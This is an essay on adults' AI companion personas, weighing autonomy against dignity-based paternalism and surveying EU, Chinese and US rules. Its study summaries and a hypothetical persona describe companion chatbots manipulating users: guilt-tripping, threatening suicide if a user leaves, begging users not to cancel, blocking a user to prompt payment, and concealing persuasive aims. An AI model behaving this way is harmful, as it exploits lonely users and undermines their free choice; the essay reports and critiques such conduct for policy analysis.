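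A persona's apparent needs seem to influence users more in longer relationships. Guilt had no detectable effect in De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute chats, but several of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees felt responsible for their companions. Thirteen of the 16 interviewees also shared excerpts of their chats in a diary study. When one man said he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it now wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. Another user's companion repeatedly asked her whether she really loved him. A third user's AI boyfriend blocked her after arguments, and having to win him back used up her free messages and led to a demand for payment.

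In the worst case, a companion threatened to kill himself if the user left. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to keep people from leaving, but another user had created this character, basing him on a mentally ill man in a book. Language models are also trained on stories full of clingy lovers, so the threat could have arisen without anyone at the company planning it. This matters more for deciding how much to blame the company than for deciding whether the user was free, since the threat frightened her either way. A sample of sixteen people, some of whom had already posted about their romances online, can't show how common any of this is.

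Companies can make users feel close to a chatbot without hidden influence. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 adults chat with a companion for ten minutes. People who had designed its avatar themselves felt more rapport with it. When the chatbot covertly copied their writing style, they were less satisfied, probably because it seemed inconsistent. Denise gave Martin his accent and his farm, and she could see any effect this had on her.

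### Leaving the app and leaving the persona

A user may stay because the company makes it hard to leave. Rauh and colleagues found that four of the five apps, all except Nomi, were unclear about how to cancel a subscription. This would be just as objectionable in a gym, and it has a simple remedy.

It is harder to tell whether the choice is free when a user can't bring herself to leave. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees decided to give up the companion app Kindroid but couldn't stick to the decision, because the characters waved and moved their mouths so convincingly. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) collected 79 Reddit entries in which people rated ways of cutting down. The most common method, stopping or using the chatbot less, had mixed results. One person had repeatedly deleted a ChatGPT account. Such people fail the third condition, at least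 for a time, because they have decided to leave but can't.

Many others do leave. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 interviewees had ended their AI relationships. One had hesitated to leave because of an emotional farewell conversation. When she logged back in several years later, she found that the companion had "missed" her. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year. An update then made it colder, and the user grieved and left for good.

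Grief like this shows that leaving was painful, not that it was impossible. Some users can make leaving less painful by taking the persona with them. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that people move their companions to other AI platforms, usually to keep them stable when a company changes the underlying model. If Denise could do this, she could stop using the company's product and still talk to Martin.

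### Wanting more and benefiting

The fourth condition is about what Denise thinks of her wish. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this idea famous in 1971 with an example of two drug addicts. Both crave the drug, but one hates the craving and wishes it did not move him to act, while the other is content with it. A person can therefore endorse a strong desire or want to be rid of it.

Psychologists make a related distinction between wanting something, or being driven to seek it, and liking it, or enjoying it when it arrives. A person can also want or like something without benefiting from it. For example, someone may check their phone forty times a day, yet enjoy it less each month and be no better off.

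Kirk and colleagues designed their trial to separate liking a chatbot, wanting it and benefiting from it. They measured liking by asking how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting mainly by asking how sad people felt when conversations ended. Over the four weeks, people with warm versions came to find them less engaging but felt sadder when conversations ended. Their sense that the chatbot understood them also fell, slightly faster than among people with cold versions. Their mental health didn't improve either, so the average participant with a warm chatbot ended up wanting it more without any measurable benefit.

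This is cause for concern, but most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. They may simply have been sorry that it was ending. Responses also varied a good deal, and 45% of participants came to both like and want the chatbot more, as one would expect in a friendship that was going well.

People can endorse an activity without benefiting from it. A man can follow a bad football team for forty years, gain nothing that a wellbeing questionnaire would detect, and be glad that he did. The trial gives Denise a reason to reconsider talking to Martin if she expects him to cure her loneliness, but much less reason if she talks to him because she likes hearing about the pigs. Her own answer after seeing the evidence is therefore a better guide to whether she endorses these conversations than an average score.

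A period without the chatbot might help people find out what they endorse. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for a single day. Two weeks after the trial, people who had taken the long break reported less AI use than the others. Some may have decided they had been using it more than they wanted to. However, about half of the participants shared their usage records, which showed no significant difference between the groups, so the long break may have changed what people thought about their AI use more than how much they used it.

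A more difficult problem is that a companion can influence the user's judgement about whether to endorse it. In Kirk and colleagues' study, warm chatbots made participants keener on future AI companionship. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building confidence, but that companions might weaken it by encouraging addictive behaviour or dependence. If two years with Martin have led Denise to approve of Martin, her approval may seem worth little.

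But people acquire most of their tastes this way, including their fondness for their spouses. The philosopher John Christman suggests asking whether a person would have resisted the way her desire developed if she had paid attention to it. Denise could read her old chats and see two years of jokes and questions about her shifts, and she would probably not object. She probably would object if she discovered that the company had tested hundreds of phrases on her to see which made her feel most alone, and her earlier approval would then no longer count for much.

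### Does loneliness make the choice unfree?

Critics of companions can accept all four conditions and still object that lonely people have no real choice. This objection could rest on the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti's view that a choice isn't voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. Olsaretti imagines a woman who is free to leave her desert city but stays because she would die crossing the desert, so she doesn't stay voluntarily. A second woman lives in a city surrounded by an electrified fence, but she stays voluntarily because she has everything she wants there and has never wished to leave.

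Denise, who has her sister and chose not to date, resembles the second woman more than the first. She may sometimes be lonely, but loneliness isn't why she talks to Martin. (Olsaretti's second woman also suggests that the third condition is too strict for people who have no wish to leave.)

Some users do resemble the woman in the desert. They would much prefer a human friend and turn to a chatbot because nobody else is available. But this doesn't entitle others to overrule them. A patient who will die without an operation has no acceptable alternative either, yet her consent is valid, and a surgeon who refused to operate because she "had no choice" wouldn't be helping her. Consent under threat is different because the person who benefits from it has taken away the better options. A mugger does this, but a company that sells chatbot companions usually didn't cause its customers' loneliness.

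A ban would also leave such users with one fewer option. In *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), Chinese users who faced losing their companions argued that some people turn to AI because they have no other emotional support, so removing it may leave them with even less. They proposed milder measures, such as time reminders, limits on particular functions and longer notice before a service closes, and wanted adults to choose their companion's role for themselves.

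The best answer to them is that a chatbot might itself crowd out other options. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who gave it up for a day, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also met more people in person. Giving up AI had apparently led some of them back to other people, since they said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI.

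This is only indirect evidence about companions, because more than four-fifths of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and all of them had been willing to stop for $40 a week. They also had someone else to ask for a recipe or an idea. A widower with no family nearby wouldn't gain a friend if the government closed his companion app. To improve his choices, the government would have to add something, such as a lunch club or a Sunday bus service. He could then decide whether he still wanted the companion.

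Loneliness also matters because it makes people easier to exploit. Governments have long faced a similar problem with moneylending. They usually let poor people borrow, but many restrict what lenders may do to borrowers who have nowhere else to go. A persona can reduce a lonely user's alternatives further by telling her that nobody else understands her, or by complaining when she sees her boyfriend. Two of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had companions that behaved roughly like this.

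### Two users of the same app

Suppose Owen, a 36-year-old surveyor, uses the same app as Denise. Another user wrote his companion, Tess, who is much clingier than Martin. When Owen says goodnight, Tess usually has one more thing to tell him, and when he tries to cancel his subscription, she begs him not to abandon her. He has cancelled twice and come back within a week both times. He knows Tess is software. When asked on a quiet Sunday, he says he would like to keep her, but talk to her for an hour after work rather than until two in the morning.

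| Condition | Denise and Martin | Owen and Tess |
|---|---|---|
| Knows it is an AI | Yes | Yes |
| Isn't manipulated | Yes: Martin lets her go | No: Tess uses hooks and begs |
| Could leave | Yes, though she would miss him | No: he has tried twice and failed |
| Would endorse the wish | Yes, she has thought about it | Yes, for an hour a day |

Given Denise's result, soft paternalism allows an official to do little more than make sure she has the facts. The official may not take Martin away for her own good. Her choice could still be unwise, and someone who wants to overrule it can appeal to hard paternalism, objective dignity or harm to others, but each needs its own defence.

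Owen's two failures permit only interference that would make his choice more voluntary. A regulator could require the company to stop Tess from begging and to let him cancel without going through her. It could also impose a short delay before he can rejoin. Like Mill's man at the damaged bridge, he should then be free to go ahead if he still wants to. Deleting Tess would go too far, because it would take away the hour a day he endorses as well as the late nights he doesn't.

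If Owen still can't stop at night once the begging has ended, the company could let him restrict himself by setting a limit in the daytime that he can't lift at midnight. Imposing the limit against his wishes would be harder to defend, because it would require evidence that he can't act on his own decisions, and the average result of a trial can't provide that.

A regulator will rarely know which users are like Owen and which are like Denise, so it has to write one rule for the app. A rule against begging would help Owen and wouldn't affect Denise, because Martin doesn't beg. A ban on companions would be excessive even for Owen, and it would overrule Denise's choice, which meets all four conditions.

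## What do current laws restrict, and do they rely on dignity?

None of the main laws in Europe, China or the United States forbids adults to have AI companions. Most protect children or make sure users know they are talking to software. A regulator who wanted to help Owen without overruling Denise could borrow from several of them. Only one, a treaty, gives dignity as a leading reason for concern about humanlike AI, and it restricts very little by itself.

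### A treaty that helps both sides

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. Article 7 does not mention personas, but it requires member states to respect human dignity and individual autonomy from the design of an AI system to its retirement.

The convention's explanatory report is more specific. It lists things that people who build and run AI should avoid, such as reducing individuals to "mere data points" (Council of Europe, 2024). The last item is anthropomorphising AI systems "in a way which interferes with human dignity". This evidently refers to humanlike design, since users' own tendency to anthropomorphise isn't part of building a system. The wording also implies that some humanlike design is compatible with dignity, but the report gives no examples of design that is or isn't.

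Two paragraphs later, in paragraph 55, the drafters call autonomy "one important aspect of human dignity". They want people to have control over how AI affects their lives, which includes "allowing individuals to shape their experiences" with it. Denise shaped hers when she gave Martin his accent and his pig farm. A government could therefore cite paragraph 53 against Martin, and Denise could reply with paragraph 55. But the drafters also say autonomy needs protection because AI is good at imitation and manipulation, so paragraph 55 would also support a rule against begging.

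Neither paragraph would decide a case. The report states at the outset that it may help readers understand the convention but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. The convention's drafters deliberately kept its principles general, did not intend to create new human rights, and let each state choose between statutes, guidance and other measures. States have more latitude over private companies than over their own agencies, and the convention binds only states that ratify it. A parliament that wanted to ban AI personas from professing feelings could cite the report, but it couldn't claim that the convention required the ban.

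### The EU's rules on manipulation and disclosure

Two articles of the EU's AI Act, which is binding on companies, matter for AI companions. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the same harm requirement. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

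Many of companion apps' tactics don't meet the condition about harm. A "one more thing" that delays a goodbye by a minute or two hardly causes significant harm. Tess more plausibly meets the condition because she has kept Owen paying and awake against his own plans, but a regulator would have to show harm beyond some tired mornings. Loneliness isn't a listed vulnerability, though a lawyer could argue that it is part of a person's social situation.

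Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. An app marketed as an AI companion may therefore not need to add a disclosure for a user like Denise. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the Act did not change the date for this rule.

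The preamble to the EU AI Act describes the practices banned in Article 5 as contrary to EU values, listing dignity first, followed by freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law. But the conditions a regulator has to prove concern impaired choice and harm, so the regulator doesn't have to show that a persona is degrading.

Newer European proposals mostly concern children and design. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, though parents could consent to use from age 13. The resolution isn't binding and wouldn't restrict adults. In 2025 the Commission also consulted on a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law against manipulative and addictive design. It could affect adults' AI companions by limiting what apps may do to keep customers.

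Italy has already cut off adults' access to an AI companion, but it did so under data protection law. In February 2023 its privacy regulator ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It later fined the company 5 million euros.

### China's ban on inducing dependence

China has gone further than any Western country in regulating AI companions for adults. Five government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, ways of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and similar tools are exempt unless they do this too.

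Article 8 contains the most unusual provision, which protects users of every age from emotional dependence. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, a provider may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships. It is unclear whether a provider must do all of these things to break the rule. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* treats dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives. The translation reads more like a description of one process, in which excessive catering causes dependence and the user's relationships suffer. If that reading is right, Martin would be allowed, because Denise still sees her sister every Sunday.

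Other articles deal with how a provider runs the service:

- It may not make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a goal of the service.
- It must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, and must remind them prominently if they show signs of excessive dependence.
- It must prompt users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use.
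- It must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not keep the conversation going to hold her there.

The last of these would ban Tess's hooks and, unlike the EU's Act, would not require a regulator to prove significant harm. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the two-hour reminder as being for users who show signs of dependence, but in the full translation it applies to all users.

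The measures are much stricter for minors. Nobody may offer them virtual relatives, partners or other intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use any other humanlike service the measures cover. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a mode that has time limits and reminders of reality and lets parents block particular characters.

Article 6 encourages providers to expand into companionship for the elderly, as long as they do so in an orderly way. This suggests that the government does not think AI companionship in itself offends human dignity.

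The official aims are much broader than dignity. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists healthy development of the industry, national security, the public interest and the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. The measures mention dignity only where they prohibit content, such as verbal abuse, that harms users' "personal dignity" and mental health. Providers must also respect social morality, which could allow officials to object to particular personas on moral grounds.

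Adults give up some privacy for this protection. Providers must collect a user's age and contact details for a guardian or emergency contact, and must alert that person if the user appears about to harm herself or appears to be suffering a major financial loss. If Denise lived in Chengdu and had a bad night, the company could phone her sister, who would then learn how much Denise had told Martin.

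### How Chinese users lost their personas

Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026) reports that the assistants Doubao and Qwen told users on 4 July that they would stop offering customisable characters on 15 July. Tencent's Yuanbao had removed its own on 30 June. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security, though most of them probably never built a character. The only count of Doubao's custom characters is Sixth Tone's figure of more than 8 million, from May 2024.

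The measures did not require this. They ban virtual partners only for minors, which implies that adults may have them, and they do not prohibit characters that users write themselves. They require a safety assessment, reliable identification of minors and protection against dependence, but a company could in principle have done all of this and kept the characters.

The companies gave little explanation for the change. Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that Doubao's notice attributed it to a "product adjustment". An industry observer told them that the characters may also have had little commercial value. Lv (2026) reports in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* that ByteDance and Alibaba both cited uncertainty about the new rules, because the government had not yet published detailed standards.

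Fear of fines explains little of ByteDance's decision, because the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has endangered someone's life or health. But regulators can also order a service to stop, and app stores have to act against apps that break the rules. By keeping millions of characters that it hadn't written and couldn't easily check, ByteDance would have risked its main assistant. It instead sent users to Maoxiang, its separate app for talking to characters, where a regulatory problem would do less damage. Lv cites analysts who expect other companies to separate companions from their main assistants too.

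So an adult in China could still have a companion after 15 July, but she might not be able to keep the one she had. Doubao users could take screenshots or export text from a read-only archive until 15 October. The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* reports that Qwen offered no such archive and that neither app let users transfer a working character. People who moved to Maoxiang had to rebuild their characters there. Tang, who wrote stories with her own characters, tried this but soon gave up because the new app showed advertisements and its AI kept falling out of character.

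Some users grieved the loss. Li Linlin, 24, told Fu (2026), in *‘I still miss him’*, that she cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend she had exchanged about 700,000 words with. She compared the loss to parents forcing a couple apart. The postgraduate who talked to Scaramouche had at one time spent more than five hours a day talking to him. She told Sixth Tone that he had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt, and after the shutdown she saved his voice by running old messages through text-to-speech software.

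Chen, who had modeled a persona on her ex-boyfriend, gave a more mixed account. She said her chats had become an addiction and made her cling to the past, and that she had begun to value the persona more than her real memories of him. She resembles the people the rule was meant to protect, but losing the persona didn't end her attachment to it. She joined a group defending users' rights, tried Maoxiang, and paid for another copy of her ex on a third service. She would gladly pay Doubao to bring the old one back.

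Users also protested, some by deleting the apps and others by urging people to phone the authorities and the companies. Several proposed that companies check users' real names or charge for access, to keep children out without taking companions away from adults. One young woman in Chengdu told Fu she suspected the government wanted women to have more babies, and said many people shared her suspicion, although the measures don't mention birth rates. Just Security reports that some parents of small children were relieved. Some commenters on the social network Weibo thought the companies were simply being efficient.

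These accounts show that adults can lose more under a rule than its text requires, but they don't show how most users felt, because journalists interviewed people who were upset. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should let users mourn, save memories and take their characters with them. The measures require providers to give advance notice when they close a service, and they let users copy their chat records, but those records don't let users keep talking to their characters.

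Smaller apps kept running after the big platforms complied, and Just Security points out that users may move to them. Its report also describes Maoxiang's privacy policy as vague about age checks, which the app "may" require. If the most attached users end up on apps with weaker protections, the shutdown will have made regulators' job harder.

### Twelve American states

辛 (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, contrasts the draft of China's measures with early laws in New York and California in *价值嵌入与程序防御*. According to 辛, American legislators let users decide how intimate to be with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats AI companions as a matter of social relationships and shared values. This description is still roughly right for adults.

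Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots. According to Tech Policy Press, those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026. Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

All twelve laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. Adults benefit from both requirements. New York's 2025 law, for example, requires operators to remind users that they are talking to an AI at least once a day, and every three hours in a long chat. The New York State Senate says the law is meant for "vulnerable people of all ages" who are looking for someone to talk to. In California, an operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person might otherwise believe it was human, so Denise would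 probably see fewer notices there.

Several states also bar chatbots from posing as therapists or other licensed professionals. These are rules about honesty, like older laws against pretending to be a doctor. They allow a persona to be kind to someone who is sad, as long as it doesn't claim to be licensed.

The laws in ten of the twelve states, all but New York and Rhode Island, include special protections for minors. Operators must take steps to prevent practices such as rewarding minors for chatting longer or advising them not to talk to adults. Connecticut is stricter and forbids offering a minor a companion that is foreseeably "capable of" certain harmful interactions, even if none occur. Most of these duties apply once an operator knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor, but Colorado and Georgia also require operators to make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages.

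Washington's rule that a chatbot must not expressly represent itself as human could affect an adult's persona more than lawmakers intended. If Denise's persona, Martin, tells her that he grew up on a pig farm, the chatbot is arguably representing itself as human, even though she chose the story. A sensible court would probably read the claim in context, as it would an actor's lines. But a cautious company might stop Martin from talking about his childhood at all.

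### New York's age check

On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second New York law, which regulates chatbots' personalities in much more detail. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that operators may not provide to anyone under 18. Some are plainly dangerous, such as promoting suicide or drug abuse. Others describe almost everything that makes a persona humanlike:

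- suggesting that the AI is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or feels human emotions
- implying a personal relationship with the user
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattering the user
- asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using personal information that the user shared in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago

Despite its title, the law applies to any generative AI system that keeps up an adaptive conversation, so it covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. Customer service bots and some specialised tools are exempt if they can't talk about anything outside their purpose.

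Adults may keep all of these features, but an operator can provide them only after using an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. Lawyers at Fox Rothschild note that most other companion laws protect minors only when the operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18. New York reverses that burden, so every user gets the child's version until the operator determines that they're an adult (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*).

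If Denise moved to New York and refused the age check, Martin could no longer tell her he loved her, ask how she was feeling or remember her colleagues' names from the day before. Ticking a box that says "I am 54" would not be enough, because operators may rely on a user's own word only when she says she is a minor. Operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps her anonymous to the operator, and they must normally delete what they collect straight after the check. The check is a modest burden for most adults, though it may deter someone who has told nobody about her companion.

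The law could restrict adults more if companies decide that checking users' ages isn't worth the trouble. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so a company with many casual users might prefer to give everyone the plainer version, much as Doubao removed characters that Chinese law had allowed.

The stated reason for the law is children's safety. Gioino (2026) reports in *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* that Hochul said "too many tragic incidents" could have been prevented, and that no company should offer children chatbots that encourage self-harm or pretend to be their friend. In a memo Brinsa describes, the law's sponsor objects to chatbots that make young users feel guilty by simulating sadness when the users abandon them. This is an objection to manipulation, and the word "dignity" does not appear in the law.

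Before passing the bill, legislators removed two provisions but made the rule on flattery stricter. The first version, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would also have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I" or "me" when talking to minors, and would have let injured people sue. It covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, while the law covers flattery in general, which might include a tutoring chatbot telling a child "well done". In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said the law's broad terms leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

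### Congress, adults and free speech

The United States has no federal law like China's ban on inducing dependence in adults. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test the safety of their AI companions. Almost a year later, Just Security found that the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action. State attorneys general have been more active. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under ordinary consumer protection law, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults.

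The best-known federal bill is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors. Adults could still use them, but companies would have to verify every user's age and tell every user that the AI isn't human, both at the start of a chat and every 30 minutes after that. These reminders would be four times as frequent as in China.

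Tennessee's Senate Bill 1493, introduced in December 2025, went much further. It would have made it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI to give emotional support through open-ended conversation, act as a companion or simulate a human being. It made no exception for willing adults, so Martin's developers could have gone to prison. Tennessee isn't among the twelve states with companion laws, and the Tennessee law that Tech Policy Press lists concerns only chatbots and mental health care.

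Any American law that tried to stop a persona from professing love to adults would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. A state might answer that it was regulating a product's design, and that software has no right to speak. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI, declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. But she held that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. Denise would rely on that right. She could also cite a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home, since declarations of love are much milder than obscenity.

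Dignity would be an especially weak argument in an American court. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a Washington, D.C., ban on certain signs outside foreign embassies. The city had defended the ban as protecting diplomats' dignity, but the court thought a dignity standard too subjective to justify restricting speech. The case concerned political protest, which courts protect more strongly than almost anything else, but it still helps explain why American drafters write about safety and deception, and rarely about dignity.

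Mandatory notices and age checks are easier to defend. The state can usually require a business to disclose plain facts about its product, such as that it is an AI. Warnings about harm are more contentious. In November 2026 the technology industry group NetChoice sued New York over a law that forces social media sites to display warnings written by the state. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) presents the law as forcing websites to speak for the state. A notice telling Denise that companions cause loneliness could meet the same objection, particularly since the evidence for it is mixed. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks for pornographic websites, even though they burden adults. New York's check would apply to much more ordinary conversation, so the state can't assume the same result.

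Companies may also have to sue quickly. The AI company xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on software that makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, arguing that the ban restricted speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, and the ruling doesn't settle how far a state may go in restricting what AI produces.

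### How often dignity is the reason

| Measure | What it restricts for adults | Main stated reason | Can adults keep a companion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Nothing directly | Dignity and autonomy | Yes, unless national law forbids it |
| EU AI Act | Harmful manipulation; undisclosed AI | EU values including dignity; transparency | Yes |
| China's measures | Inducing dependence; obstructing exit | Security, public interest and lawful rights | Yes, though big platforms removed custom ones |
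| Twelve state companion laws | Undisclosed AI; chatbots without a crisis procedure | Honesty and safety | Yes |
| New York's October 2026 law | Humanlike features before an age check | Children's safety | Yes, after the check |

Dignity is a leading reason in one of these five, where it is paired with autonomy. The EU includes it among several values, and China mentions it in connection with verbal abuse. It does not appear in New York's new law or among the four principles that Tech Policy Press identifies in the twelve state laws.

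Some legislators who voted for New York's law may well find it degrading for anyone to be in love with a chatbot. But they justified the law by pointing to children, who are easier to deceive and whom the state has more freedom to protect from their own choices. To stop Martin from telling Denise that he loves her, legislators could reuse the law's ban on suggesting that an AI feels human emotions. They would need a different justification, though, because Denise is 54 and knows that Martin doesn't love her.

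## Which restrictions on adults' personas could be justified?

A parliament that stopped Martin from telling Denise he loves her would probably have to defend the ban in court. In Europe and many other places, judges would apply a proportionality test, which has four steps:

1. **Legitimate aim.** The government must be pursuing something it may lawfully pursue.
2. **Suitability.** The restriction must help to achieve that aim, at least a little.
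3. **Necessity.** No milder measure would achieve the aim equally well.
4. **Balancing.** The gain must be worth what people lose.

A restriction has to pass every step. If a town bans dogs from its park to keep the grass clean, the ban has a legitimate aim and is a suitable way to achieve it, but it will probably fail on necessity because the town could instead fine owners who don't clean up.

In *Human Dignity and Proportionality Analysis* (2015), the German legal theorist Robert Alexy gives two rules for balancing principles. The more a measure damages one principle, the more important satisfying the other must be. And the more serious the interference, the more certain the government must be of the assumptions behind it. An untested theory about dependence might therefore justify requiring a line of on-screen text, but not deleting a user's AI companion.

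### When judges can't weigh dignity

Germany's constitution declares dignity inviolable. The legal scholar Manfred Baldus explains in *Menschenwürdegarantie und Absolutheitsthese* (2011) that, on the prevailing reading, dignity has absolute priority and judges can't balance it against other constitutional values. Once they find a violation, they never reach the fourth step. If a German court held that Martin's declarations of love violate Denise's dignity, her two contented years with him would not count against a ban. If it found no violation, this argument for a ban would fail.

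In practice, German judges often do some weighing before they decide whether dignity has been violated. Alexy describes a 1978 case in which an accused man had grown his hair and beard in custody. The authorities wanted to change them by force so that witnesses could see him as he used to look. The Constitutional Court found no violation of dignity, because the interference was fairly slight, solving crimes was an "outweighing public interest" and the purpose was not to humiliate him. The first two reasons amount to weighing the interference against the public interest.

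Alexy thinks judges should weigh dignity openly. His critics fear that this would reduce dignity to one consideration among many. He replies that dignity would still prevail in clear cases, such as racial persecution or degrading prison conditions, and that judges would need to balance it against other considerations only in borderline cases. Martin is surely a borderline case at most.

Other legal systems treat dignity more like an ordinary public interest. In the laser-game case, the European Court of Justice accepted dignity as a reason for Germany's restriction, then checked that it went no further than necessary. The Council of Europe's report on its AI convention calls dignity and autonomy foundational values, but it leaves states to balance competing interests and fit their measures to how severe and likely the harm is. A judge who takes this approach can find that Martin slightly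 offends dignity and still strike down the ban.

Alexy's "weight formula" shows what such a judge would have to decide. Each side gets three scores:

- how serious the interference with its principle is, or would be if the government did nothing (1 for light, 2 for moderate, 4 for serious)
- how important the principle is in the abstract (on the same scale)
- how reliable the assumptions are (1 if certain, 1/2 if plausible, 1/4 if merely not evidently false)

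The judge multiplies the three scores on each side, then divides the product for the restricted right by the product for the government's aim. A result above 1 favours the right.

Suppose, with invented scores, that a ban on declarations of love interferes moderately with Denise's private life (2), that private life has moderate weight (2), and that both assumptions are certain (1). Her side scores 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. Dignity has the highest abstract weight, 4. If Martin's declarations are a slight affront to dignity (1) and the theory behind that judgement is merely not evidently false (1/4), dignity scores 1 × 4 × 1/4 = 1. Dividing her score by dignity's gives 4, so Denise wins. If the declarations are a serious affront (4) and the theory is plausible (1/2), dignity scores 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 8. The ratio is then 0.5, so she loses.

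A judge still has to choose the scores, but the arithmetic shows that the dispute is about how bad the affront is and how sure anyone can be of it. Denise can also argue that choosing her own relationships is part of her dignity. Alexy notes that dignity's extra weight cancels out when dignity is on both sides. If her side also gets a 4 for abstract weight, even the version she lost becomes a tie, 8 ÷ 8, which seems about right because the dignity on both sides is hers.

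### Five restrictions and two aims

The table gives the results for competent adults who know the persona is an AI. "Dignity" here means objective dignity, because a government that wants to protect autonomy is mostly trying to prevent manipulation.

| Restriction | Aim: protecting dignity | Aim: preventing manipulation or harm | Does the aim change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users that the persona is an AI | Passes, but does little for users who know | Passes, but does little for users who know | No |
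| Repeated reminders | Fails on suitability | Fails on suitability until someone shows that they work | No |
| Ban on manipulative retention | Passes, even if nobody comes to harm | Passes | Only how far the ban reaches |
| Ban on professed feelings | Passes the first three steps if such declarations are degrading | Fails on necessity | Yes |
| Removal of companion personas | Passes the first three steps only if the relationship itself is degrading | Fails on necessity | Yes |

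### Telling users what a persona is for

A notice that Martin is an AI places almost no burden on anyone, so either aim could justify it. It also does very little for people who already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, which is practically the same. At least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI, so almost no one learned anything new from the label. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

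A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including an order to hide its aim of persuading them. In this group, the chatbot moved opinions by only 6.3 points. People rated it as colder and more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier.

A companion app could disclose its purpose in the same way. Telling Owen that Tess is software doesn't help him, but telling him that she is instructed to delay his goodbyes might. The effect may not carry over from political arguments to romance, though, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that it may fade as people get used to the notice. Because a company could also be dishonest about its purposes, they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

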